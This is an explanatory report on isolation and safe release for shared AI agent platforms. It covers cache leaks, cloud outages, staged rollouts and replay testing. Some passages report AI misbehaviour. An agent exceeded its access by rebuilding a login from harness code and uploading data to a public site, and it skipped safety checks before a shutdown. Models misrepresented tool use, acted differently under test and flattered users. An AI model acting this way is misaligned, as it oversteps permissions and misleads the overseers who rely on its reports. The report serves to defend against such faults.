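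Giving each user a separate cache ends the timing leak, as *Mirage* (2026) notes, but loses the savings from shared text. Sun and colleagues estimated the cost by replaying 5,713 requests with the public instructions of well-known coding agents placed before them. Full separation made the requests 2.3 to 3.1 times as expensive. Letting customers share the cache for the public instructions, but not for anything after them, added only 1.7% to 2.5% to the cost and exposed no private text. This compromise looks worthwhile for a shared agent, as long as the operator never puts customer data in the part it treats as public.

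### Restoring someone else's conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues also found a more direct leak in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on one's own hardware. Its server can optionally save a conversation's state so that a client can resume it later. With this option on, the server checks that a client has a valid key before restoring a conversation, but doesn't check that the conversation belongs to that client.

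The test used two clients with different keys. The first held a conversation containing a random secret and saved its state. The second then requested the saved state, and the server restored it in all 200 trials. When the second client had the model continue the conversation, the secret appeared in 126 of the 200 replies. Gemma and Qwen each repeated it in all 50 of their trials, Nemotron in 25 of 50 and Phi-4 in one of 50. Phi-4's low rate offers little protection, because the server had already given the second client the first client's conversation.

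The paper treats llama.cpp as consumer software. The researchers tested no commercial clouds, and the paper does not say whether any run the program, so the 200 out of 200 result is weak evidence about the risk on large AI platforms. The researchers found 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone could reach over the internet, but a server is open to this attack only if it has the option switched on and serves several clients. The same underlying mistake could occur in any serving software that confirms a caller is a customer without confirming which one.

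Old text can also stay in a server's working memory. After 12 simulated customers had used the same llama.cpp process in turn, the researchers could still read prompts from 11 of them. A patch that wiped some of the leftover data cut the amount of readable text by 69%, but prompts from 11 customers remained. An ordinary client cannot read this memory, but an attacker who broke into the process could read earlier customers' text as well as current requests.

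### The ChatGPT exposure of March 2023

ChatGPT's servers cached user information in Redis, a fast data store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to redis-py, the open-source library that connected the servers to Redis. The servers reused each connection for many requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer could stay on the connection and go to the next request. Usually the leftover data was the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes it was the expected type and the server showed it to the wrong user.

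Some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats. TechRadar's *When ChatGPT went down it might have taken your credit card details* reports that the fault may also have revealed payment information for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. According to besthub.dev's *How a Redis Client Bug Exposed ChatGPT User Data*, that information included names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, but no full card numbers. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and sent the library's maintainers a patch.

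OpenAI's own code had requested the right user's data, so a review of that code alone could easily have missed the fault. But OpenAI contributed to the problem with a change on March 20 that increased the number of cancelled requests, which made mix-ups more likely. Its servers also accepted any answer of the right type. The fix included an extra check that cached data matched the user who requested it.

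Agent platforms keep many temporary copies of this kind. The threats to AI applications listed in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) include caches that store two users' data under the same lookup key and sessions that reuse context from an earlier session. Labeling data by customer and checking the label on every read, as Salesforce's platform does, guards against both. This check works even if nobody knows where the fault is, so with it the ChatGPT fault might have produced error messages instead of exposing data.

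### Separate machines for code that agents write

Many agents write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. If the code runs on the same machine as the rest of the service, it may be able to read other customers' files or the operator's keys. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, had this problem at first because the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote were all on one machine.

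In an early test, the agent's access to GitHub, a site for storing code, expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure from it, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials for later. On another occasion, it had to read a screenshot but had no tool for that, so it uploaded the image to a free public website that extracts text. No attacker was involved in either case.

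Microsoft now runs the model's code in a small virtual machine for each agent and keeps the harness outside. It chose virtual machines over containers because each virtual machine has its own kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers on one machine share a kernel, so a flaw in it could let code in one container reach the others. The virtual machines also block outside connections that Microsoft hasn't allowed, which would have stopped the screenshot upload.

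Login credentials stay outside the virtual machine too, as in Anthropic's design. Programs inside it receive a placeholder that works for only one operation at one destination, so stealing it is almost useless. A secret can still enter as ordinary data, for example when the agent opens a file that contains a password. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model reads them.

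Running each agent in its own virtual machine does not separate two customers who use the same agent. AWS's service, described earlier, separates them by starting a virtual machine for each session. Neither arrangement protects the key-value cache, because every call to the model leaves the virtual machine and joins other customers' requests on the model server.

A virtual machine also cannot prevent a harmful action that the agent has permission to take. Microsoft had told its agent to shut down certain machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one in its memory. Microsoft now requires a person to approve every change the agent makes to a live system.

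### When one customer uses up the capacity

One customer's runaway agent can delay or block calls from all the others, which is known as the noisy neighbour problem. Zhang and colleagues list endless loops and bursts of tool calls among the ways an AI application can become overloaded. Suppose each task at the hypothetical operator takes ten calls to the model, so its 1,000 customers together make about 1,400 calls a minute. Suppose also that the model provider allows 2,000. If one customer's agent gets stuck in a loop and makes another 1,000 calls a minute, demand rises to 2,400, and a sixth of all calls must wait or fail. More than half of those would probably belong to other customers. Limiting each customer to 100 calls a minute would keep the total at about 1,500.

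AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP02 Implement tenant-aware performance isolation and throttling* warns that limiting requests only at the entry point is not enough, because one accepted request can start a long job that makes thousands of calls. The limits can be looser when the system is quiet, to use spare capacity. AWS also recommends an alarm when a customer approaches its limit, which may be an early sign that an agent is stuck. But these limits control only the volume of work, so an agent that issues wrong refunds at a normal pace would stay well within them.

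### Laboratory results and real exposures

Of these cases, only the ChatGPT exposure is publicly known to have shown real users other people's data. Wu and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues attacked servers they had set up themselves. Gu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues tested live commercial services, but they controlled both accounts and used random or invented text. They showed that an ordinary paying customer could have detected another customer's text, but not that anyone did.

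The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that there have been none, because a cache probe looks like an ordinary request and the victim loses nothing they would notice. The ChatGPT fault was easier to discover because users could see strangers' chat titles.

Still, most attackers would probably rather steal a credential that covers several customers, because it gives access to whole records at once. A successful cache probe reveals only that someone sharing the cache sent a certain text, not who sent it, and it works only until the entry expires. For most operators, accidental mix-ups and shared credentials are likely to be the bigger danger. Cache probing matters more if an operator has only a few customers who compete with each other, such as five rival banks, because a match tells one bank that the sender is one of the other four.

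## What do cloud outages show about keeping failures small?

In several of the largest recent cloud outages, a small mistake in a shared part of the system reached a huge number of customers, sometimes within seconds. The companies published detailed accounts, often with times to the minute. These accounts are useful to operators of shared agents, who also send instructions and settings from one place to every customer and may run their agents on the same clouds.

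### A data update that skipped the staged release

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and watches for attacks. It had about 29,000 customers at the time of its outage in July 2024, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updated its software in two ways. New code went to CrowdStrike's staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Data describing new attack techniques had to pass an automatic check but then went out without these stages.

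On 19 July, one of these data files crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in February. The definition for a new type of detection rule listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. Tests missed this because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st input. The first rules sent to customers did too. The July file contained the first rule that needed a particular value for that input. The program tried to read past the end of its list of inputs, and because it runs in the operating system's kernel, the whole computer crashed.

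CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had been offline, but it did not repair those that had already crashed. About 99% of the Windows computers were back online by 29 July, ten days later. CrowdStrike now releases such data in stages too, pausing after each, and lets customers decide when and where to install it. Even a very small first stage would probably have revealed this fault, since the crash came soon after a computer loaded the file.

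### A policy that reached every region within seconds

Google Cloud divides its servers into regions and releases new code one region at a time, but this did not prevent a worldwide outage in June 2025. Ventrata, whose online checkout relied on Google Cloud, reproduces Google's full report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is allowed and within the customer's usage limits. Google had added code to it on 29 May with a bug that only a certain kind of policy data could trigger. No such data existed during the release, so the code reached every region without trouble. On 12 June, Google added a policy that had blank fields by mistake. Google copied policy data worldwide within seconds to keep usage limits consistent, so Service Control began crashing repeatedly in every region.

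Google's engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. After 40 minutes, they had disabled the new code everywhere with its emergency off switch. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google (2025) lists more than 70 affected cloud products, including access to its Gemini models, as well as Gmail and nine other office products. Google posted its first public report after about an hour, because the outage had also taken down its status page.

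Running a separate copy of Service Control in each region gave no protection here because all the copies ran the same code and received the same data. Google has promised to spread such data gradually in future, even where the business would prefer instant updates. It also promised to keep new features in critical programs off at first, so that it can turn them on region by region.

### Services that depended on one region

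The AWS outage of October 2025 started in one region, Northern Virginia, but some of its effects reached customers elsewhere. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how it began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book, and AWS had automated the updates to DynamoDB's entry. One updating program ran unusually slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. A second program, which was deleting outdated lists, then deleted the old list while it was in use. This left the entry empty, and the automation could not repair it.

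Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the whole disruption lasted about 14.5 hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers depends on DynamoDB, and its registrations of those servers expired during the outage. The system then tried to renew so many at once that they expired again before it could finish, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, an automatic health check tested new servers before their network connections were ready and took working machines out of service. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services.

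Some customers in other regions could not sign in to the AWS control panel. Redshift, a data-analysis service, had a defect that made it look up users' groups in Virginia wherever the customer was. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region could not run queries with one common type of login.

AWS's support site switched over to its backup in another region as planned. The site still relied on a system that supplied account information, and AWS had designed it to ignore that system if the system failed to respond. But the system returned invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

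An operator that runs separate copies of its agent may have similar hidden dependencies. Ten copies with separate memories might all fetch their credentials from one vault or call the same model provider. Switching off each shared service during a test would show which copies can work without it. AWS also plans to limit how much capacity a failed health check can remove from one system. A limit on refunds per hour would similarly reduce the damage from an agent's failure, whatever the cause.

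### An oversized file and a faulty off switch

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. It uses a machine-learning model to tell people from bots. The model reads a data file that Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes and sends to all its machines. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The file normally has about 60 entries, and the software that read it could handle up to 200. The new file exceeded that limit, so the software crashed and people visiting customers' websites saw error pages. Most of Cloudflare's core traffic stopped, and it was largely back to normal after about three hours. All services had recovered after nearly six hours.

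The engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare was changing the database one part at a time, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part had produced it. Good and bad files alike went to the whole network. The gradual change to the database therefore caused sudden changes across the network worldwide, and it also made the cause harder to find.

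Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software. That version did not crash, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots turned away real people.

The second outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw had the maximum severity rating of 10.0 (TechInformed, 2025). Cloudflare needed to inspect larger portions of each request and was introducing that change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off through a separate settings system that reaches every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

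The engineers followed the standard procedure for the off switch, which had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on this type of rule. Doing so triggered a bug that had existed for many years, and the older software began returning errors. The outage affected 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted 25 minutes. Cloudflare had already decided after the November outage to release settings gradually, but had not finished the work.

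### How Cloudflare changed its releases

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) sets out the company's repair plan, "Fail Small". Before the outages, new software had to pass a series of checks. It went first to employees, then to free customers, then to growing shares of everyone else, and it could be reversed automatically. Changes to settings skipped all of these steps. The company concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

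Cloudflare completed the programme in 2026. A new system called Snapstone packages each settings change, releases it gradually and monitors the network's health as the change spreads. If the network's health worsens, Snapstone restores the earlier settings without waiting for a person. Cloudflare now releases most internal settings changes this way.

Cloudflare also decided what each important part of its network should do when it receives bad settings. If possible, the part keeps using the last settings that worked, which engineers call failing stale. If there are none, the network can either carry on without the broken part ("fail open") or refuse the request ("fail closed"). The bot detector now tries its old file first and otherwise lets traffic through, because Cloudflare considers a few unwanted bots less harmful than an outage. According to a note in Google's code, programs should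 similarly carry on if the service that checks usage limits has an internal error.

An agent's designers also have to decide what it should do when an update or a service fails, and the right answer depends on the task. If a new refund rule fails to load, the agent can usually keep using last week's rule. If the service that checks a customer's permissions is down, the agent could still answer questions about opening hours but should not issue refunds. Old settings are a poor fallback when the update was meant to remove something dangerous, such as access to a tool that attackers have learned to misuse.

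Failing closed creates its own security risk, because people look for ways around a service that has stopped. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies that had improvised, including who had approved emergency routing changes, whether staff had moved work to personal devices, and whether there was a plan to undo the workarounds. If an AI agent stops suddenly, its operator's customers may paste confidential records into another chatbot.

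Another part of the programme splits services into separate copies for different groups of customers. Cloudflare has done this for Workers, which runs customers' own code. Free customers get each new version first, and the most critical customers get it last and more slowly. The company released new versions of Workers more than 50 times in one week this way, so gradual releases can still be frequent. But free customers bear more of the risk. They may also use the product differently, so a fault that only large customers would trigger could pass the early stages.

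Both outages lasted longer because Cloudflare's own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April 2026. It now expects a repeat of the November fault to affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system reverses it. Cloudflare's estimate is plausible for a fault that causes errors immediately.

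### Cells and shuffle sharding

Cloudflare's separate copies are much like cells, which AWS compares to the watertight compartments that keep a leak in one section of a ship from flooding the rest. Cells share no stored data. A program called a router sends each customer's requests to the right cell, and AWS recommends keeping the router as small as possible because every customer depends on it. With ten equal cells, a failure in one leaves 90% of requests unaffected. An operator can build cells without adding servers by dividing the ones it already has.

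Dividing a service into cells makes each failure smaller but does not automatically reduce the total damage. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* acknowledges that a service with *n* cells might have *n* times as many failures, each with 1/*n* of the impact, which would leave the total unchanged. AWS argues that cells still reduce the total because they fail less often and recover faster. A cell has a fixed maximum size, so engineers can test it at full load and have fewer machines to examine when something goes wrong. The operator can also update one cell and wait before updating the next.

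How long the operator waits between updating one cell and the next makes a large difference. Suppose the hypothetical operator divides its 1,000 customers into ten cells of 100, and a faulty update takes six hours to notice. If every cell gets the update at once, customers spend a total of 6,000 hours on the faulty version. If the operator updates one cell an hour, six cells have it by the time anyone notices, and the total is 100 × (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 2,100 hours. If it waits at least six hours after the first cell, the total is 600 hours. The pause between cells should be at least as long as a fault usually takes to show up.

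One customer can still disrupt the others within a cell, or in a service without cells. AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* describes a "poison request", which triggers a bug and crashes the server that handles it. The customer's software tries again, and the request crashes another server. Limiting the number of requests does not help much, since one is enough to crash a server. If any server can handle any customer, a single customer can bring down the whole service.

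Dividing servers into fixed groups limits this damage. If eight servers are split into four pairs, a poison request can crash only the pair that serves its sender. All customers on that pair then lose service, which is 25% of the total if customers are spread evenly.

AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains how to do better with the same eight servers. Each customer gets two servers, but the pairs can overlap. One customer might have servers 1 and 4, and another servers 1 and 8. The number of possible pairs is:

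**8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28**

If a customer on servers 1 and 4 sends a poison request, both servers crash. Only customers with the same pair, about 4% (1 in 28), lose both of their servers. Another 12 of the 28 pairs include only one of the crashed servers, and the remaining 15 include neither.

The method works only if requests move to the surviving server when the other one fails. Otherwise, customers on the 12 overlapping pairs would lose about half their requests. The share of failed requests would be 25%, the same as with fixed pairs, but the failures would affect 46% of customers (13 of 28 pairs) instead of 25%. The six surviving servers also need spare capacity, because each has to handle about 29% more work if all customers are equally busy.

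The protection improves quickly with more servers. Amazon's DNS service has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. No two domains share more than two servers, so an attack that overwhelms all four of one domain's servers leaves every other domain with at least two working servers.

For a shared agent, shuffle sharding would help when a document crashes the harness or a customer's agent gets stuck in a loop. It does little about wrong actions such as mistaken refunds, because they don't cause the kind of server failure that would send the request to another server. Retrying is also riskier for agents, because a server may crash after sending a refund but before recording it. The second server would then send the refund again, unless the payment tool recognises duplicates.

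### Where the comparison with agents holds, and where it fails

The comparison with cloud outages is closest for releases. An agent's instructions, settings and lists of tools are data that an operator can send to every customer at once, often without touching any code. Adding a sentence to the shared instructions can change what the agent does for every customer, so it needs the same gradual release as new code. The person adding it may see it as a small edit, much as CrowdStrike treated its detection rules as routine data.

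Gradual release can also miss dormant faults. The mismatch at CrowdStrike went unnoticed for almost five months, the bug at Google for two weeks and the one behind Cloudflare's December outage for many years, until new data or an unusual command triggered them. Similarly, an operator might release a new tool gradually while hardly any agent uses it, see no problems, and months later instruct every agent to use it. That instruction would need its own gradual release, even though the tool had already had one.

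Outages are much easier to notice than misbehaving agents. An automated test at Cloudflare detected the November fault three minutes after the first customer errors, and alerts in December came just as quickly. An agent that misreads a refund policy keeps working, and its replies may be fast and polite. Cloudflare's older software failed in a more similar way in November, when it kept handling traffic but treated every visitor as a bot. Whether a trial release can catch such faults in a new model depends largely on what the operator measures. A system like Snapstone reverses a change when its measurements get worse, so an operator that measures only errors and response times would let the refund mistake spread to every customer.

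Reversing a change also undoes less of the damage when an agent is involved. Most services began to work again when Google switched off its faulty code, but restoring an agent's old instructions does not recover refunds already paid or messages already sent. CrowdStrike had a similar problem, because the crashed computers still needed repair after the company withdrew the file.

Cells that run the same model share its faults, just as Google's regions shared the bug in Service Control. Backup hardware can also share faults, as it did in a power failure in London in October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a data centre there had a main and a standby controller to start its emergency generators. An underground cable failed while engineers had the second power line disconnected for repairs. Both controllers ran the same logic and read the same sensors, which detected voltage on the disconnected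 line, so neither started the generators. The batteries ran out, and the disruption lasted just over six hours. Customers in neighbouring zones also had trouble, partly because so much work moved there at once.

Cloudflare, by contrast, benefited by accident from running two versions of its software. Only the newer one crashed in November, and only the older one failed in December. An operator could similarly keep some cells on a different model or on the previous version. A single fault would then be less likely to affect every customer, though faults would still occur and the operator would have to test everything twice. The operator could also compare the cells. If refunds rose only in those with the new model, the model would be a likely cause.

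### When a fix cannot wait

When an update is a security fix, gradual release leaves the customers who receive it last exposed for longer. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both built their fast routes for this reason. Attackers change their methods quickly, and a detection rule that arrives a day late may be useless. Cloudflare describes the speed of its settings system as a feature and says that in December it needed to get ahead of attackers.

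The December outage is weaker evidence for releasing changes quickly than it first seems. Cloudflare was already gradually releasing the urgent change, which let it inspect larger requests. The change that caused the outage only turned off a testing tool that had no effect on customers' traffic. That change was part of a security fix but could have waited.

How quickly to release a fix depends on how likely it is to be faulty and how dangerous a delay is. Suppose the hypothetical operator has a fix for a prompt injection that works against all its customers. The fix has a 5% chance of being faulty, and a fault would again take six hours to notice. Releasing it to everyone at once would result in an average of 0.05 × 6,000 = 300 customer-hours on a faulty version. Releasing it to one cell an hour would reduce this to 0.05 × 2,100 = 105. But customers would then wait an average of 4.5 hours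 for the fix, which would add about 4,500 customer-hours of exposure to the attack.

The gradual release thus avoids 195 customer-hours of faulty operation but adds 4,500 hours of exposure. It is worth doing only if an hour on a faulty version does at least 23 times as much harm as an hour without the fix. That could easily be true if no attacker knows about the weakness yet, since most hours of exposure would then do no harm. If attackers are already using it, the operator should probably release the fix much faster, with a short test on one cell to catch obvious failures. Delaying an ordinary improvement does not leave customers exposed in this way, so there is little reason to rush it.

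Operators may face this choice more often as the number of security fixes grows. In November 2026, several outages hit large organisations within about a week. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that Microsoft's email service was down for nearly a day, which left 450 million users without their inboxes. Microsoft blamed two bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months. A router problem at the US Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations.

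The US government said there was no indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed them to companies fixing security flaws on a much larger scale than before. AI models have found thousands of such flaws in recent months, so companies have more fixes to release and less time to test each one. This does not show that AI caused any of the outages, and a router can fail even when no one has rushed a fix.

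An operator can also make fixes less urgent by limiting in advance what an attack can do. Cloudflare argues that the architecture around a vulnerability matters more than how fast the patch arrives. If an agent's credentials cover only one customer and its tools cannot send data to unknown addresses, a new injection attack can do less harm while the fix goes out cell by cell.

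## Can a trial release catch a bad model update?

A trial release limits the damage from a bad update only if the fault occurs during the trial and someone recognises it. An AI agent's harmful error may be too rare to turn up in a few thousand tasks. Users may even like the faulty behaviour, as they did when OpenAI tested an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

### From offline tests to full release

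A cautious operator releases a new version in five steps. It runs the version on prepared test questions (offline tests), then on customers' past tasks without letting it act. Next it gives the version to a small share of customers, then to larger shares, and finally to everyone. The first two steps put no customer at risk, but they are less realistic than the later ones.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar sequence for ChatGPT. The company ran offline tests of skills such as maths and coding, had experienced staff chat with the new model, and checked its safety. It then ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and habits. A release can also start with selected organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's did, with paying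 customers due to follow within days.

New instructions, tools and settings should go through the same steps as a new model. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends numbering every version of the instructions, the tool permissions and the limits on what the agent may decide alone, and starting each new version on 5% to 10% of traffic. The operator should also test the parts together, because a new refund tool and new instructions may each work with the old version of the other but fail together.

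A customer should stay on one version throughout a task. Suppose the old version marks a refund "approved" before sending the money, while the new version treats "approved" as meaning the money has been sent. If the customer is switched between those two steps, the shopper never gets the refund, even though each version works correctly on its own. Switching mid-task also makes it hard to tell which version caused an error. Some agents work on one task for hours or days, so the operator has to keep the old version running until its last tasks finish.

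### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model by replaying past conversations. The researchers take real conversations with the current model, remove its last reply and have the new model write one instead. An automatic grader counts how many of the new replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The researchers use these counts to forecast how often users will encounter each kind. After the release, they can check the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

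OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test of replay on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When a misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time. Replay's median forecast of how common a misbehaviour would be was off by a factor of 1.5.

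Some forecasts were much worse. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay setup and the live service, which engineers can probably reduce. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall as replay, because many rates hardly changed. Replay is most useful when a new version behaves differently from the old one, which is when the operator most needs a warning.

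Replay also makes it harder for the model to recognise a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass most offline tests and then misbehave with customers. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions can have real effects. If a replayed agent could issue real refunds, the test would cause the harm it was meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used a coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool responses and some live services that it could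 read but not change. A judge was then shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had them, which is close to chance.

OpenAI has since used the method for a major release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast based on employees' coding sessions. There is less evidence for agents sold to businesses. The main study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, and it replayed only one reply at a time. An operator of a shared agent would have to compare its own forecasts with what happened after a few releases before relying on them.

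### How long a trial has to run

A trial with 1% of the hypothetical operator's 1,000 customers covers 2,000 tasks a day. Suppose a new version takes a harmful action in one task in 10,000. The chance that this happens at least once in *n* tasks is:

**chance of at least one fault = 1 − (1 − fault rate)ⁿ**

On the first day, the chance is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. For a 95% chance, the trial needs about 30,000 tasks, which takes 15 days. If monitoring notices only half the faults, it needs 60,000 tasks and 30 days. Larger trials are faster:

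| Share of customers | Tasks a day | Time for a 95% chance of seeing the fault | If monitoring notices half the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 15 days | 30 days |
| 5% | 10,000 | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 20,000 | 1.5 days | 3 days |
| 100% | 200,000 | 3.6 hours | 7.2 hours |

A clean first day is therefore weak evidence that the update is safe. If *n* tasks pass without a fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). After 2,000 clean tasks, it could still be as high as one in 667, which would mean 300 harmful actions a day once every customer had the new version.

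A small trial limits the harm done before anyone reacts to a fault. If a retailer discovers a wrong refund only when it checks its accounts three days later, a full release will have produced about 60 wrong refunds in the meantime, compared with an average of 0.6 in a 1% trial. The trial does not reduce the number of harmful actions it takes to produce the first visible one, and the table shows that a full release reveals the fault sooner, within hours.

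These figures also assume that a single fault is enough to raise the alarm, which requires someone to recognise it as a fault in the new version. Many monitoring systems only count warning signs, such as complaints, which also occur with the old version. Suppose 1% of tasks normally lead to a complaint and the fault raises this to 1.01%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the operator would need more than 15 million tasks on each version. Detecting a fault that doubled complaints to 2% would take only about 2,300 on each. Counting complaints is therefore a good way to find common faults, but finding rare ones requires someone to examine individual actions, for example by checking every refund above a certain amount.

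Replay can provide the same number of tasks much sooner. The operator's customers produce 30,000 tasks in 3.6 hours, so replaying that many would cost roughly 15% of a day's model bill, plus the cost of simulating the tools and grading the results. No customer would be at risk, and the sample could include 30 tasks from each of the 1,000 customers. The live trial would still be necessary, because past tasks do not include the new things customers will try, and a simulated payment system may not fail in the ways a real one does.

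### Faults that only a few customers can trigger

Faults rarely affect all customers equally. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 customers give refunds in yen, a currency without cents, and the new version misplaces the decimal point in those refunds. A random trial of 10 customers would include none of the 20 about 82% of the time, and running it for longer would not help. The chance of missing all 20 falls to 35% with 50 customers in the trial and 12% with 100. The operator would need about 140 customers to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20.

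Choosing varied customers works better than choosing many. If the operator groups its customers by currency and takes at least one from each group, the trial will include a customer who uses yen. Grouping by industry would help much less, because the 20 customers who use yen might be spread across every industry. The useful categories are those that change what the agent does, such as its tools, its permissions, the languages it uses and the documents it reads. A trial of ten customers cannot cover every combination, but one customer can represent several categories. Rare combinations that no trial customer has are good candidates for replay.

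The operator could instead send 1% of every customer's tasks to the new version. This would include about 40 tasks a day from the 20 customers who use yen. If the fault affects one in 50 of their tasks, it has a 55% chance of appearing on the first day. But every customer's agent would then follow slightly different rules from one task to the next. A shopper who asks twice about the same refund could get two answers. This method is safer for tasks that don't depend on each other, such as sorting incoming emails.

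### Forecasting behaviour that is too rare to see

Some faults are too rare for any trial of practical size to catch. OpenAI says its replay method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of one million conversations would probably miss. That rate would mean about 720 failures a quarter across Salesforce's 7.2 billion tasks.

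In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures. They estimated how often each request would lead to misbehaviour if someone sent it many times, whereas an ordinary test tries each request once and records a pass or a failure. A request that fails once in 1,000 tries will almost certainly pass a single test, but if customers send 3,000 requests like it, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure.

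Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and these follow a regular pattern. If *p* is a request's probability of causing misbehaviour, the researchers convert it into a score, *s*, and find that the highest scores lie close to a line:

**log(share of requests that score above s) ≈ a × s + b, where s = −log(−log p)**

They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend the line to rarer requests. A test of 1,000 requests can show how the probabilities grow from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1%. The line then estimates the probability for the worst 0.001%, or about one request in 100,000.

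When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for deciding which risks to investigate, but too coarse for approving a release. For the hypothetical operator, a factor of ten could be the difference between 20 harmful actions a day and 200. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, and it relies on only ten data points, so chance can strongly affect a forecast.

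Several groups have since adapted methods for estimating rare events to language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reviews this work, which includes studies of rare inputs, the randomness in a model's replies, and signals inside the model that may show a failure is close. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling. But if a new tool makes possible a failure that no past conversation could trigger, replaying them won't reveal it.

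### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept the model from flattering people.

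The offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. The company decided to trust the favourable test results over the expert testers' impressions.

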